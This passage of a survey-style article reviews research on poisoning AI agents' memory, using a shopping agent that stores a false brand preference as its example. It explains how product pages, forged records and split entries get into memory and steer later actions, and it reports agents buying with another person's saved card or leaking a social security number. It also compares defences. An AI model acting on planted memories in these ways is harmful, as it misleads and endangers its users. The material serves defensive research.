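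Bu and colleagues say that existing provenance defences don't cover their attack. That seems right for the choice of a search tool, since the rules that Xu and colleagues propose let outside material support read-only actions. It may be too strong for purchases, because the same rules require the user's confirmation before an agent buys anything on the strength of such an entry. Neither paper tested this combination. (A later section covers these designs.)

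Naming the owner of a stored login can help keep an agent out of another person's account. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose memory held another person's login in place of the user's own. The agents worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that includes a shop. When the notes didn't name the login's owner, the agents acted in the other person's account in 92 of 305 runs. When otherwise identical notes named the owner in the sentence, they did so once.

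Putting a name in a tag at the end of the line worked less well. With Claude Sonnet 5, it reduced misuse only from 31 to 28 of 35 runs. In one run, a DeepSeek agent ignored such a tag and bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card. The benchmark counted the task as a success.

The owner's name also has to be right. When So and colleagues wrote the current user's name next to the other person's login, misuse returned in 13 of 35 runs with DeepSeek and 19 of 35 with Sonnet. Putting the name at the start of the line raised those counts to 32 and 30. They conclude that the system should identify the owner from an authenticated session, by recording who was logged in, rather than infer the owner from the text. The Role Grounding Attack is a good reason for this rule, because a memory system that guesses from the text would probably write the runner's name beside the shop owner's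 preference. However, these tests used logins, and a model may not take the same care with preferences.

An agent may use another person's preference even when it is correctly labelled as that person's. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated delivery, dining and travel tasks. They gave the agents other users' preferences, labelled by user, and told them not to copy the values. One DeepSeek agent still booked and paid for a business-class flight because another user preferred business class. Such misuse seems uncommon. The researchers confirmed it in 235 (3.5%) of the 6,809 failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences, although their screening may have missed some cases.

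### A reminder at the moment of writing

Bu and colleagues tested a defence in which the platform gave the memory system extra context before each memory write. This context identified the current user and the post's publisher, and specified that "user" in a quotation meant someone in the publisher's own conversation. The platform also instructed the system to label every preference with its owner, or "unknown" if the owner was unclear. The table gives the share of requests for which the agent chose the attacker's tool.

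| Memory system | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.2 | 6.4 |
| LangMem | 97.6 | 11.8 |
| Hindsight | 79.6 | 31.8 |
| Mem0 | 98.4 | 54.5 |
| MemOS | 98.8 | 57.3 |
| Average | 94.3 | 32.4 |

The reminder reduced the attack's success rate to about chance on A-MEM and LangMem, but the attack still worked for more than half the requests on Mem0 and MemOS. One possible reason is that the researchers ran A-MEM and LangMem with a model they chose, but used the other three systems through their providers' services, whose built-in instructions may have weakened the reminder.

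The test used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 110 requests and a single run per memory system. It didn't check whether the reminder also makes a system discard things the user really said, or whether an attacker could reword the post to get around it. The reminder works only if the platform can identify which agent published what. Product pages and forwarded emails often lack that information. The memory system would then have to mark the entry's owner as unknown, and the agent would have to not treat the entry as its user's preference.

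## How different memory systems keep and spread a false preference

Even with the reminder in place, the Role Grounding Attack steered 57% of tool choices on MemOS but only 6% on A-MEM, so the choice of memory system can matter a lot. Yang and colleagues designed MemoryDojo, the benchmark mentioned earlier with eTAMP, to compare such systems. They plant one text in one tool result and track it through up to 59 later sessions.

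### Five ways to store a session

In MemoryDojo, an agent works through a series of tasks, one per session. It starts each session with only the request and whatever its memory system retrieves. In the first session, the researchers add the planted text to something a tool returns, such as an email or a document. After every session, the memory system receives the request, the agent's actions, the tool results and the final answer. It does not receive the entries it retrieved for that session, so it can't spread the planted text just by copying its own output.

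The benchmark has 155 of these series, which Yang and colleagues call trajectories. Each of 93 trajectories draws all its tasks from one of four domains: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed series after a long history of ordinary chats. None of them involves shopping, so applying the results to a shopping agent is an inference. The travel goal is closest to what a seller would want, because the attacker tries to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. In the other domains, the attacker tries to make the agent send an email, a message or $10 that the user didn't ask it to send.

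| System | What it stores | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | One note per session, with links to related notes | Up to five notes, often with much of the session's text |
| Graphiti | The session's text, and a graph of people, things and relations | Up to ten relations from the graph, without the text |
| Letta | Conversation history, an archive and a small core memory | The core memory every time, and up to five results from each of the other two |
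| Mem0 | Short facts that a model extracts | Up to 20 facts |
| Memora | Short facts, search cues and the sessions behind them | About ten facts, with the linked sessions |

Mem0 is the clearest case of consolidated memory, and A-MEM comes closest to trajectory memory. The other three store both summaries and longer records. Letta's core memory resembles ChatGPT's saved memories, which Tenable found in the context of every response.

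### From storage to behaviour

In these results, the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted is the product of two numbers:

affected tasks = r × a

Here r is the share of later tasks for which the system retrieved any planted content, and a is the share of those tasks in which the agent acted on it. The table gives percentages for GPT-5.6-Luna in the 93 single-domain trajectories. The number before each arrow is for a plain planted text, and the number after it is for one adapted to the memory system.

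| System | Injection rate | Retrieved (r) | Acted on, once retrieved (a) | Affected tasks | Trajectories with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 → 97.9 | 89.8 → 93.4 | 23.4 → 47.1 | 21.0 → 44.0 | 45.7 → 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 → 100.0 | 33.4 → 30.6 | 23.2 → 30.4 | 7.8 → 9.3 | 24.7 → 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 → 95.7 | 64.9 → 72.2 | 23.6 → 64.1 | 15.3 → 46.3 | 16.7 → 50.5 |
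| Mem0 | 60.8 → 77.4 | 56.7 → 71.7 | 13.9 → 29.3 | 7.9 → 21.0 | 14.5 → 39.8 |
| Memora | 97.9 → 98.9 | 86.2 → 92.8 | 23.7 → 32.1 | 20.4 → 29.8 | 38.7 → 66.7 |

The injection rate is a lenient measure because it includes runs that stored only a recognisable fragment of the planted text. Four systems stored something in nearly every run. Mem0 stored less, possibly because its extraction step drops details that don't look like facts worth keeping.

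The systems differ more clearly in what they retrieve. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the planted text word for word, but the relations it returned for the next request did not include it. In one Memora run, the search found only harmless facts, but Memora also supplied the sessions linked to them. One of those sessions contained the planted text, which an auditor who checked only the search results would have missed.

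To adapt the text, Yang and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, a description of the memory system and the attacker's goal. The model wrote new versions and revised them using results from a separate practice environment. The researchers report that this raised the share of affected tasks by between 1.6 percentage points (Graphiti) and 31.0 points (Letta). The share grew by a fifth in Graphiti and tripled in Letta.

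With Mem0, the gain came from the adapted text getting into memory more often, while with A-MEM and Letta it came mainly from the agent acting more often on what it retrieved. In three systems, the adapted text also took effect less often than the plain text in the session where the agent first read it, including Graphiti (4% of runs instead of 23%) and Mem0 (10% instead of 21%). That gives a user less reason to suspect the source. But the agent also completed fewer of its proper tasks on A-MEM (61% instead of 72%) and Letta (54% instead of 69%), which a user might well notice.

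The ranking of memory systems depends partly on the model. Yang and colleagues reused the adapted texts on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Graphiti had the fewest affected tasks with every model, at most 9.3%, and A-MEM and Memora were consistently among the more vulnerable. Letta varied most, and with GLM-5.3-Flash it retrieved planted content for every later task, but the agent acted on that content in only 15.1% of them.

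### Persistence and propagation

Yang and colleagues use the term "persistence" for when an entry from the original memory write survives and turns up again later. Propagation happens when a later session writes the planted content into a new entry or into an old one that was harmless before.

Suppose a web page adds the false entry "prefers Brand X" to a shopping agent's memory about a runner in March. If the agent retrieves that entry in May, the entry has persisted. If the agent then recommends Brand X shoes and the system records the recommendation, the preference has propagated. Deleting the March entry no longer removes the preference, because the May record still suggests that the runner buys Brand X.

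For each task in which the system retrieved planted content, let o be 1 if the content included an original entry and 0 if not, and let d be 1 if it included a later copy and 0 if not. Every such task then falls into exactly one of three groups:

original only: o(1 − d)
later copy only: (1 − o)d
both: od

The table shows how often later copies appeared, as a percentage of the tasks with planted content.

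| System | Any later copy, plain text | Any later copy, adapted text | Later copies only, adapted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 39.7 | 62.8 | 13.3 |
| Graphiti | 18.2 | 37.3 | 17.5 |
| Letta | 22.7 | 53.5 | 0.6 |
| Mem0 | 21.9 | 46.1 | 4.3 |
| Memora | 37.7 | 52.3 | 12.5 |

Copies usually appeared with the original. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent becomes more willing to follow an instruction when several matching entries make it look like an established requirement. This is plausible, but the influence could also run the other way, since an agent that follows the instruction more often leaves more records of doing so. Removing the copies in only some runs would help settle the question.

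Once a false preference has spread, removing it is harder for a shopper than preventing it would have been. OpenAI already tells ChatGPT users to delete a remembered fact from every place it is stored. A preference that has shaped several recommendations may be spread across entries that don't mention the page it came from.

### Why fifty ordinary conversations weaken the attack

All the trajectories so far began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. In the last 31 trajectories, the memory system first processed an average of 48 ordinary chat sessions, or about 500 messages. The next table compares these trajectories with the same mixed tasks without the chats, using the adapted texts.

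| System | Retrieved, empty memory | Retrieved, after chats | Affected tasks, empty memory | Affected tasks, after chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 | 38.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 55.7 | 7.9 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 | 19.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 74.4 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

The injection rates hardly changed, so the planted text still got into memory. On A-MEM and Memora, the agent was also just as likely to act on the text once it was retrieved, doing so in about 12% of cases. Only the retrieval rate fell, because every ordinary session adds entries that may match a request better than the planted one and take its place.

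Suppose a system holds N ordinary entries and returns the best k. If each ordinary entry has an independent chance q of beating the planted one, the system retrieves the planted entry whenever fewer than k others beat it:

P = Σ C(N, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k − 1

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i entries from N. With k = 5 and an illustrative q of 5%, the system retrieves the planted entry for more than 99% of requests if there are 20 ordinary entries, but for about 44% if there are 100.

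Letta needs a different explanation, because its core memory doesn't compete for places in search results. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influenced what Letta moved into the core and how it summarised new material. If so, the competition would take place when Letta writes to memory. In an earlier test without chats, Letta's share of affected tasks dropped from 46.3% to 6.7% when the researchers planted the text halfway through a trajectory instead of at the start.

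The remaining risk is considerable over time. On Memora, 5.3% of later tasks were affected after the chats, but 45.2% of trajectories had at least one affected task. A long-standing customer with many real preferences about shoes is probably safer than a new one, since those preferences compete with the false one for the same requests. A full memory may protect a customer less if none of it is about shoes.

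### Forging the experiences behind a preference

In MemoryDojo, the attacker supplies the text that ends up in memory. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when the attacker forges the experiences from which an agent draws its own conclusion. This is the closest experiment covered here to a fabricated purchase history, although its scenarios are about workplace decisions.

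The agent reads a few records of past events and condenses them into a rule of at most 120 words. Later it sees only the rule and a new question. In one scenario, it has to decide whether to merge two customer support tickets. The sensible rule is to merge them only if the account and order details match. Pan and colleagues attacked this process in two ways:

- They replaced the stored rule with a false one. This assumes that the attacker can control what the system writes to memory.
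- They left the writing to the agent but replaced three of its four records with forgeries. In the example, a forged record describes a successful merger of two tickets whose details didn't match.

An attack counts as successful if the agent chooses the attacker's action. Pan and colleagues include only questions that the model answers correctly both without memory and with memory based on authentic records. The table gives success rates in percent.

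| Model | Rule replaced, multiple choice | Records forged, multiple choice | Rule replaced, free answer | Records forged, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64.1 | 71.8 | 86.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 83.0 | 48.7 | 89.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.7 | 44.1 | 82.7 | 44.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4 | 19.1 | 58.0 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.6 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.7 | 66.2 | 48.2 | 68.1 |

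In the multiple-choice tests, forging the records worked about as well on average as replacing the rule (55% and 56%), even though forging requires no control over the memory write. With free answers, replacing the rule worked better (77% against 57%).

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much easier to mislead with forged records than with a false rule. In a further test, forged records led DeepSeek to write a rule favouring the attacker's action for 59% of the questions, and when it did, it chose that action 92% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote such a rule for 24% of the questions and followed it 70% of the time. Claude's resistance therefore came mostly from writing fewer of these rules. Both models seem more likely to follow a false rule they wrote themselves than one someone else put in their memory. But this comparison isn't quite fair, because the forgeries that led a model to write the rule may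 have been the most plausible ones.

A memory system that stores separate records without deriving a rule from them is still vulnerable. When Pan and colleagues gave an agent the two most relevant records for each question, at least one was forged every time, and the attack succeeded in 110 of 219 cases (50.2%).

With three of four records forged, though, the one genuine record had little chance to compete. The equivalent in shopping would be a seller adding three fake orders to the history of a customer who had made only one real one. But the test may also have been harder for the attacker than shopping would be. Each model could already answer correctly without any memory, so the forged records had to override that answer. In shopping, a model has no prior information about whether the runner likes Brand X.

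Some other tests in MemForm used only authentic records. DeepSeek answered 29% of the questions correctly when it learned from a misleading selection of four records, and 96% when it learned from the full pool of about nine. An agent that learns from a customer's last few orders could similarly infer the wrong preferences if most of those orders were gifts.

The order of the records mattered too. Pan and colleagues used the same six records each time, three favouring each action, with those favouring the attacker's action last. DeepSeek chose the attacker's action for 53.7% of the questions when it revised its rule after every record, and for none when it read all six together. For Claude, the figures were 33.5% and 1.7%. Periodically rebuilding a profile from the whole purchase history might therefore protect against a misleading run of recent orders, but it wouldn't remove forged orders.

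Pan and colleagues tried five defences on DeepSeek, and the best reduced the success rate of forged records only from 66.2% to 60.7%. None of the defences had independent information about where a record came from.

### Four ways into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, compared the routes by which false content gets into memory in the first place. They distinguish four write channels:

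- The agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something.
- The agent applies a standing policy, such as "save relevant information", to whatever it reads.
- The system summarises a conversation when it becomes too long or ends.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

They trace the danger to nine structural weaknesses. Two are in the model, which doesn't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of who said what. Two are in the prompts, which are vague about what to save and don't distinguish between sources in their instructions for summarising. The other five are in the surrounding system. It doesn't check entries before storing them, and it puts trusted and untrusted text in the same context. An attacker can trigger a summary by making a text long enough. The system also doesn't check new skills, and an agent that refines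 its skills may build on a poisoned one.

Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six attack classes. They ran it on two personal agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. They report how often the planted content reached memory, and how often content that reached memory influenced a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that changed later behaviour.

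| Attack class | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, stored and acted on | HERMES, stored | HERMES, stored and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 36.8 |
| Command that waits for the user to say "yes" | 67.9 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 70.5 |
| Repeated claim that survives summarising | 45.1 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 59.5 |
| Plausible statement without a command | 8.3 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 27.2 |
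| False record of a past success | 31.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| Poisoned skill | – | – | 58.3 | 36.0 |

OpenClaw has no skill channel of this kind, so the last class doesn't apply to it.

Plausible statements are the class most relevant to false preferences, because they include claims about what the user wants. They changed later behaviour in about one in 200 attempts on OpenClaw and more than one in four on HERMES, even though both used the same model. HERMES saves more freely and places its memory in the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search for them. The HERMES design makes an assistant feel more attentive, but it also seems to make the assistant easier to poison.

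Plausible statements are also harder to filter. PromptArmor, the best of four existing prompt injection filters, caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable commands or other obvious signals, but only 43% of those that didn't.

One of the attackers' goals in MPBench was to influence recommendations, but the success rates above combine the results for all the goals. The test cases for email, Slack and web browsing also simplified delivery by giving the agent the hostile text in a block marked as external, with an instruction not to trust it. A shopping agent that reads a product page may get no such warning.

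### Hidden text in a product listing

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a false preference that starts in a shop listing. An agent looks at the listing for a USB drive, which contains hidden text about how the user organises private and public folders. The memory system stores this as a user preference, along with two similar claims from an email and a code comment. Later, someone asks the agent to post each line of a file online. The agent retrieves the three preferences, takes them as a sign that such uploads are normal, and publishes the whole file, including a social security number.

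The attacker in this example uses the listing only to get into the agent's memory, and the resulting harm is unrelated to shopping. The same is true of AgentLAB's memory-poisoning tests in general. In these tests, a model wrote false preferences of up to 15 words and refined them until they looked harmless. The agent then received a risky request that it would normally refuse, and the attack succeeded if the agent complied.

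| Model | Success without defence | Success when the system repeated the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.3 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | 63.3 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.3 | 27.0 |
| Qwen-3 | 48.0 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 34.6 | 24.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never carried out a malicious task injected through tool results, but false preferences in its memory still worked in 38.8% of cases. A model that has learned to reject commands in web pages may still rely on the information about the user in its memory. Repeating the user's request helped every model here, although it didn't help GPT-5.2 against eTAMP. All six models now have newer successors.

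AgentLAB also measured purchases, but in a separate attack that involved no stored preference. The agent was supposed to buy cheaply in WebShop, while text in the search results and product pages promoted more expensive goods. In one example, it bought a T-shirt for $49.99 when it would otherwise have bought a similar one for $13.71. The attack succeeded in 92.2% of cases with Qwen-3 and 5.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the persuasive text would still work if the agent had stored it in an earlier session and the pages didn't contain it.

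## Provenance, validation and isolation of stored preferences

Suppose a runner's shopping agent reads a product page for Brand X shoes in March, and its memory manager stores "prefers Brand X", although she has never mentioned the brand. A defence can act when the manager writes the entry, when the agent retrieves it in May, just before the agent uses it, or after someone notices the mistake. The entry is a hard case for defences because it contains no command and looks like something the runner might have said.

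### Four fields for every entry

Provenance addresses this most directly. A shopping agent would need at least four fields:

| Field | "Prefers Brand X" | "Needs wide-fit shoes" |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A product page | A chat with the runner |
| Speaker | The seller | The runner |
| Whose preference | Unknown | The runner's |
| Confirmed by the user | No | Yes |

The source alone isn't enough, as the Role Grounding Attack showed. If the agent treated an entry as a preference only when the third field named its own user, it would ignore the Brand X entry, provided the field was correct. Software can record a source automatically, but a language model usually has to work out whose preference a sentence expresses, and that may be the same model that made the mistake.

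Some designs also sign each entry cryptographically. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves only that an authorised component wrote the entry, not that the entry is true. Signatures protect against direct tampering with the database, but a seller can instead use a product page to get the authorised memory manager to write "prefers Brand X" with a valid signature. The paper proposes verifying what happened instead. That should help against a forged purchase history, because a shop can compare it with its own orders, but there is no event to check a preference against.

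Keeping such metadata does not have to make an agent perform worse. *MemGuard* (2026) stores the results of a verifier's checks with each memory and uses them when it retrieves, merges or archives entries. On the WebArena tasks, its success rate was 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier memory method in the comparison. The test included no attacks, though, and a verifier can judge whether a task succeeded more easily than whether a person likes a brand.

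### Trust labels that survive a summary

Provenance fields are easy to lose when memories are summarized. If the memory manager condenses ten chats and five product pages into "wide feet, cushioned soles, Brand X", the result no longer has a single source or speaker. *MemLineage* (2026) explains that a filter can't repair this at retrieval because a poisoned summary is still an authentic summary of what the agent saw, and nothing in its wording distinguishes it from an honest one.

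Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, deals with this by attaching a label to each piece of data and passing it on to whatever a program makes from that data. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES apply the idea to agents. In its simplest form, an entry e made from the inputs p₁ to pₙ receives the lowest trust among them:

t(e) = min(t(p₁), …, t(pₙ))

If the runner's own statements have trust 1 and the product page has trust 0, the summary has trust 0. The system can then let the agent use the summary to search for shoes but require the runner's approval before placing an order based on it. This would stop the Brand X entry from leading to an order without her approval, even after several rounds of summarising.

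*MemLineage* cryptographically binds such a trust label to every memory entry, records the weighted parents of entries that the agent wrote itself, and keeps a history that an auditor can check. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) likewise combines provenance labels with taint analysis, which traces how untrusted input spreads through a system.

The minimum rule limits personalisation. If the whole profile is one running summary, a single product page makes all of it untrusted, including the fact that the user has wide feet. Storing preferences as separate entries avoids this but loses the convenience of a summary. Weighting the sources would soften the rule, but somebody would have to estimate how much the page contributed. Trust labels also fail if the first one is wrong. For example, the "Summarize with AI" buttons put a company's words into the user's own request, which a system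 would probably trust fully.

### What happened when MINJA met an honest memory

Other defences judge the entry by its content. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested two of these in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They first checked how dangerous MINJA is when the shared memory already holds legitimate records. Their agent handled hospital records, not shopping. The attacker tried to make it answer a question about one patient's intensive care stay with another patient's data, and the researchers prepared 50 differently worded pretexts for the switch.

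The table gives percentages. The six legitimate records were four general health queries and two questions about the patient under attack.

| Memory and retrieval | GPT-4o-mini, injection | GPT-4o-mini, attack success | Llama 3.1 8B, injection | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty memory, up to 3 records retrieved | 100 | 62 | 100 | 52.9 |
| Six legitimate records, up to 3 retrieved | 26.7 | 6.7 | 99.95 | 0 |
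| Six legitimate records, up to 5 retrieved | 50 | 20 | 93.9 | 13.3 |
| Six legitimate records, up to 10 retrieved | 100 | 38 | 97.9 | 27.3 |

Half a dozen legitimate records were enough to defeat most of the attacks when the agent retrieved only three records. The agent chose records by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The attacker's questions contained the second patient's number as well as the first's, so they were further from a new question than legitimate questions, which contained only the first's. Llama seems to have resisted the attacks for a different reason, because the agent still retrieved planted records almost every time but the model followed the legitimate examples.

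In the last two rows, the attacker sent four requests instead of two. This made no significant difference on its own, but retrieving more records did. With six legitimate records and four planted ones, an agent that retrieves ten may be reading the entire memory. Sunil and colleagues call the first figure for each model the injection rate, but for GPT-4o-mini it rises with the number of records retrieved. It therefore seems to measure whether the planted text reached the model as well as whether the agent stored it.

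The test was small, with only one pair of patients, one question and two older models. The 6.67% figure is one in 15, so it cannot come from 50 attacks. Still, the test supports the suspicion that MINJA did better in the shop because the memory held no honest sessions about the product under attack.

### A trust score that rejected everything or trusted the attacker

The first defence that Sunil and colleagues proposed moderates input and output. It looks for suspicious phrases in a request, asks a language model about less obvious cases, then checks that the agent's answer is relevant and contains no dangerous code. Each failed check lowers a trust score, and the system stores only answers that score high enough. The paper gives no separate results for this defence.

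The second, memory sanitisation, gives each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1. It also checks for known poisoning patterns, such as a sentence that redirects one patient's number to another, and can rerun the agent's code in a closed environment. Stored entries lose trust as they age, and the agent ignores any that fall below a threshold. The researchers tested it on 101 attack requests with each of two models.

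| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate entries | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Accepted, harmless | 0 | 28 |
| Accepted, poisoned | 0 | 54 |
| Trust score of accepted entries | – | 1.0 for all |

With GPT-4o-mini, the system protected the memory by rejecting every entry, including legitimate ones. No candidate scored above 0.4. This layer explicitly blocked only two of the 101 attack requests, probably because an earlier check had caught many of the others. With Gemini, two-thirds of the accepted entries were poisoned. The retrieval filter, at a threshold of 0.5, would have removed none of them, because they had the same perfect score as the harmless entries. Ageing would later lower the scores of both kinds together.

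The scoring also compared the agent's answers with the correct ones in the hospital benchmark's dataset, but a shop has no answer key for whether the runner likes Brand X. The other checks look for dangerous code, redirected patients and irrelevant answers, so "prefers Brand X" would probably pass them all.

### Comparing memories with one another

A-MemGuard is a defence that needs no answer key. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, start from the idea that a poisoned memory may look fine alone but lead the agent to a different conclusion from its other memories. For each request, the agent retrieves several entries, four in most tests. The model reasons from the request and one entry at a time, and A-MemGuard reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of things and relations, ρᵢ. It discards entry i if

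S(ρᵢ, {ρ₁, …, ρₖ}) > τ

S measures how far one chain departs from the consensus of all k chains, and τ is the largest departure allowed. Discarded chains go into a separate store of "lessons". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if the plan resembles one of them.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. That holds for the retrieval stage in the hospital tests, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The next table shows how often AgentPoison, an attack that writes to memory directly, changed the final result. It also shows accuracy on harmless tasks. All figures are percentages, without and with A-MemGuard. DPR and REALM are retrieval methods.

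| Agent | Attack, hospital | Attack, quiz | Accuracy, hospital | Accuracy, quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 → 36.2 | 36.0 → 23.3 | 83.0 → 71.3 | 63.0 → 76.7 |
| Llama, DPR | 100 → 36.2 | 48.1 → 42.9 | 62.5 → 63.8 | 51.9 → 66.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 → 12.8 | 28.2 → 18.0 | 76.6 → 75.1 | 71.1 → 77.3 |
| Llama, REALM | 100 → 6.4 | 53.8 → 34.4 | 48.9 → 39.2 | 59.5 → 54.2 |

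A-MemGuard protects against memory poisoning, but much less at the end of the task than at retrieval. Against the MINJA attack on exam questions, it lowered the average attack success rate from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama. Its effect on performance ranged from a loss of 11.7 points in one hospital test to a gain of 14.1 points in one quiz test.

Retrieving more memories helped this defence, whereas it helped the attacker in the MINJA retest. In one hospital test, attack success fell from 42% to 4% as the number of retrieved entries rose from two to eight. Retrieving more entries makes it easier for the planted text to be included, but when the defence compares entries with each other, it also brings in more legitimate ones to outnumber the planted text.

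The vote fails if the attacker supplies most of the memories. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes an attack that floods the memory store with consistent forgeries until they become the consensus. There is nothing to compare a single memory with, so Pan and colleagues let lone records skip the comparison when they adapted A-MemGuard for MemForm.

Another problem is that true preferences often have nothing in common. "Needs wide-fit shoes" leads the agent to think about width, while the false entry "prefers Brand X" leads it to think about a brand, but so would a true preference for Brand Y. A strict threshold would discard unusual true preferences along with the false one, and could then save the reasoning behind them as an example of what to avoid. The Brand X entry might stand out if the runner's profile contains several real orders from other brands, but it would probably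 pass in a new profile.

### Entries that become harmful together

An attacker can also divide the false preference into parts that look harmless. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built a benchmark of 1,227 cases, 661 of which concern preferences, though mostly in work and computer tasks. They distinguish three levels. For the runner, these might be:

- Level 1 is a single false entry, "prefers Brand X".
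- Level 2 is a set of entries such as "wants a roomy toe box", "trusts the Z rating for toe boxes" and "only Brand X has the Z rating". Each looks reasonable, but together they leave one brand.
- Level 3 is an entry that waits for an occasion, such as "prefers Brand X for marathons". It has no effect until she enters one.

Gao and colleagues tested ten models with three kinds of memory and retrieved three entries per request. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched what the attacker wanted for some of the defences. The two defences marked with an asterisk follow the designs of Sunil and colleagues.

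| Defence | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
| Lower weight for untrusted sources | 52.4 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Novelty filter | 43.4 | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 | 94.0 |
| Consistency check | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
| These three combined | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |
| Language model as judge | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 93.8 |
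| Input moderation* | 30.8 | 14.7 | 31.6 | 39.6 | 93.6 |
| Memory sanitisation* | 27.3 | 8.4 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 93.0 |

Checks made when a memory is written work best on level 1 attacks, because the whole lie is visible at that point. A level 2 attack depends on retrieval and fails if the agent retrieves only some of its parts. When the agent retrieved all of them, they influenced the answer in 83.6% of cases, even with write-time defences in place. Giving untrusted sources lower weight therefore helped far more on level 2 than on the other levels.

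To test whether the parts really work together, the researchers removed them from the retrieved entries one at a time and then jointly:

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the drops in how well the answer matches the attacker's goal when one part is missing, and Δ₁₂ is the drop when both are missing. On average, Δ₁₂ was 0.478 and Ω was 0.176. A positive Ω means the two separate drops overlap, which fits an attack that loses much of its effect when either part is missing.

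### Running the entry through these checks

The consistency check looks like the best simple defence, but its formula suggests that it would miss the Brand X entry. It compares a new entry x with a trusted one, m:

r(x, m) = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

Here a measures how many words the two entries share, s indicates a mismatch in items such as web domains, email addresses or endpoints, and u indicates words that signal a change, such as "replace" or "switch". The system rejects the entry if r exceeds 0.58. If s doesn't cover brand names, "prefers Brand X" has s = 0 and u = 0, so r can't exceed 0.45. The novelty filter has a similar gap, because it gives new words a weight of 0.55 and rejects only above 0.68, so an entry that is merely new passes. The low rate at level 1 presumably reflects attacks that changed an address or announced an update.

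The third defence multiplies an entry's relevance by a weight for its source. Gao and colleagues used 0.9 for a summary, 0.7 for what the user says, and 0.4 for what a tool returns, such as a web page. The next table applies these weights to the invented similarity scores from the first section.

| Entry | Similarity | Weighted by original source | Weighted if Brand X comes from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
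| Prefers Brand X | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Needs wide-fit shoes | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Has a dog that sheds | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The runner's true preference now ranks first, so an agent that retrieves one entry is safe. An agent that retrieves two still gets the false entry about Brand X, because the entry about the dog ranks lower. After a summary, the false entry ranks first again and is trusted more than the runner's own words.

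The accuracy column shows little loss from these defences, but it doesn't measure how often the consistency check and the novelty filter would reject something new and true, because both admitted the harmless background records without examining them. When Gao and colleagues set adjustable thresholds on a separate sample, they accepted losing about 15% of its harmless memories. When they rejected every update, attack success fell to 3.7%, but accuracy on tasks that needed a legitimate update was only 2.2%.

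A fuller memory helped here too. When the researchers raised the number of background records in two real memory systems from 50 to 500, attack success fell by 11 to 25 points, but ordinary accuracy also fell by 1 to 8 points. With 500 records in Mem0, attacks succeeded about 21% of the time when the system searched by meaning alone, roughly half the rate when it also matched words.

### Forcepoint's risk score and OWASP's tool

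Forcepoint, whose invented travel assistant recommended a fake booking service, proposes a risk score for each memory. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, adds metadata about the source, the writer, the time and the user's confirmation, then looks for five signals:

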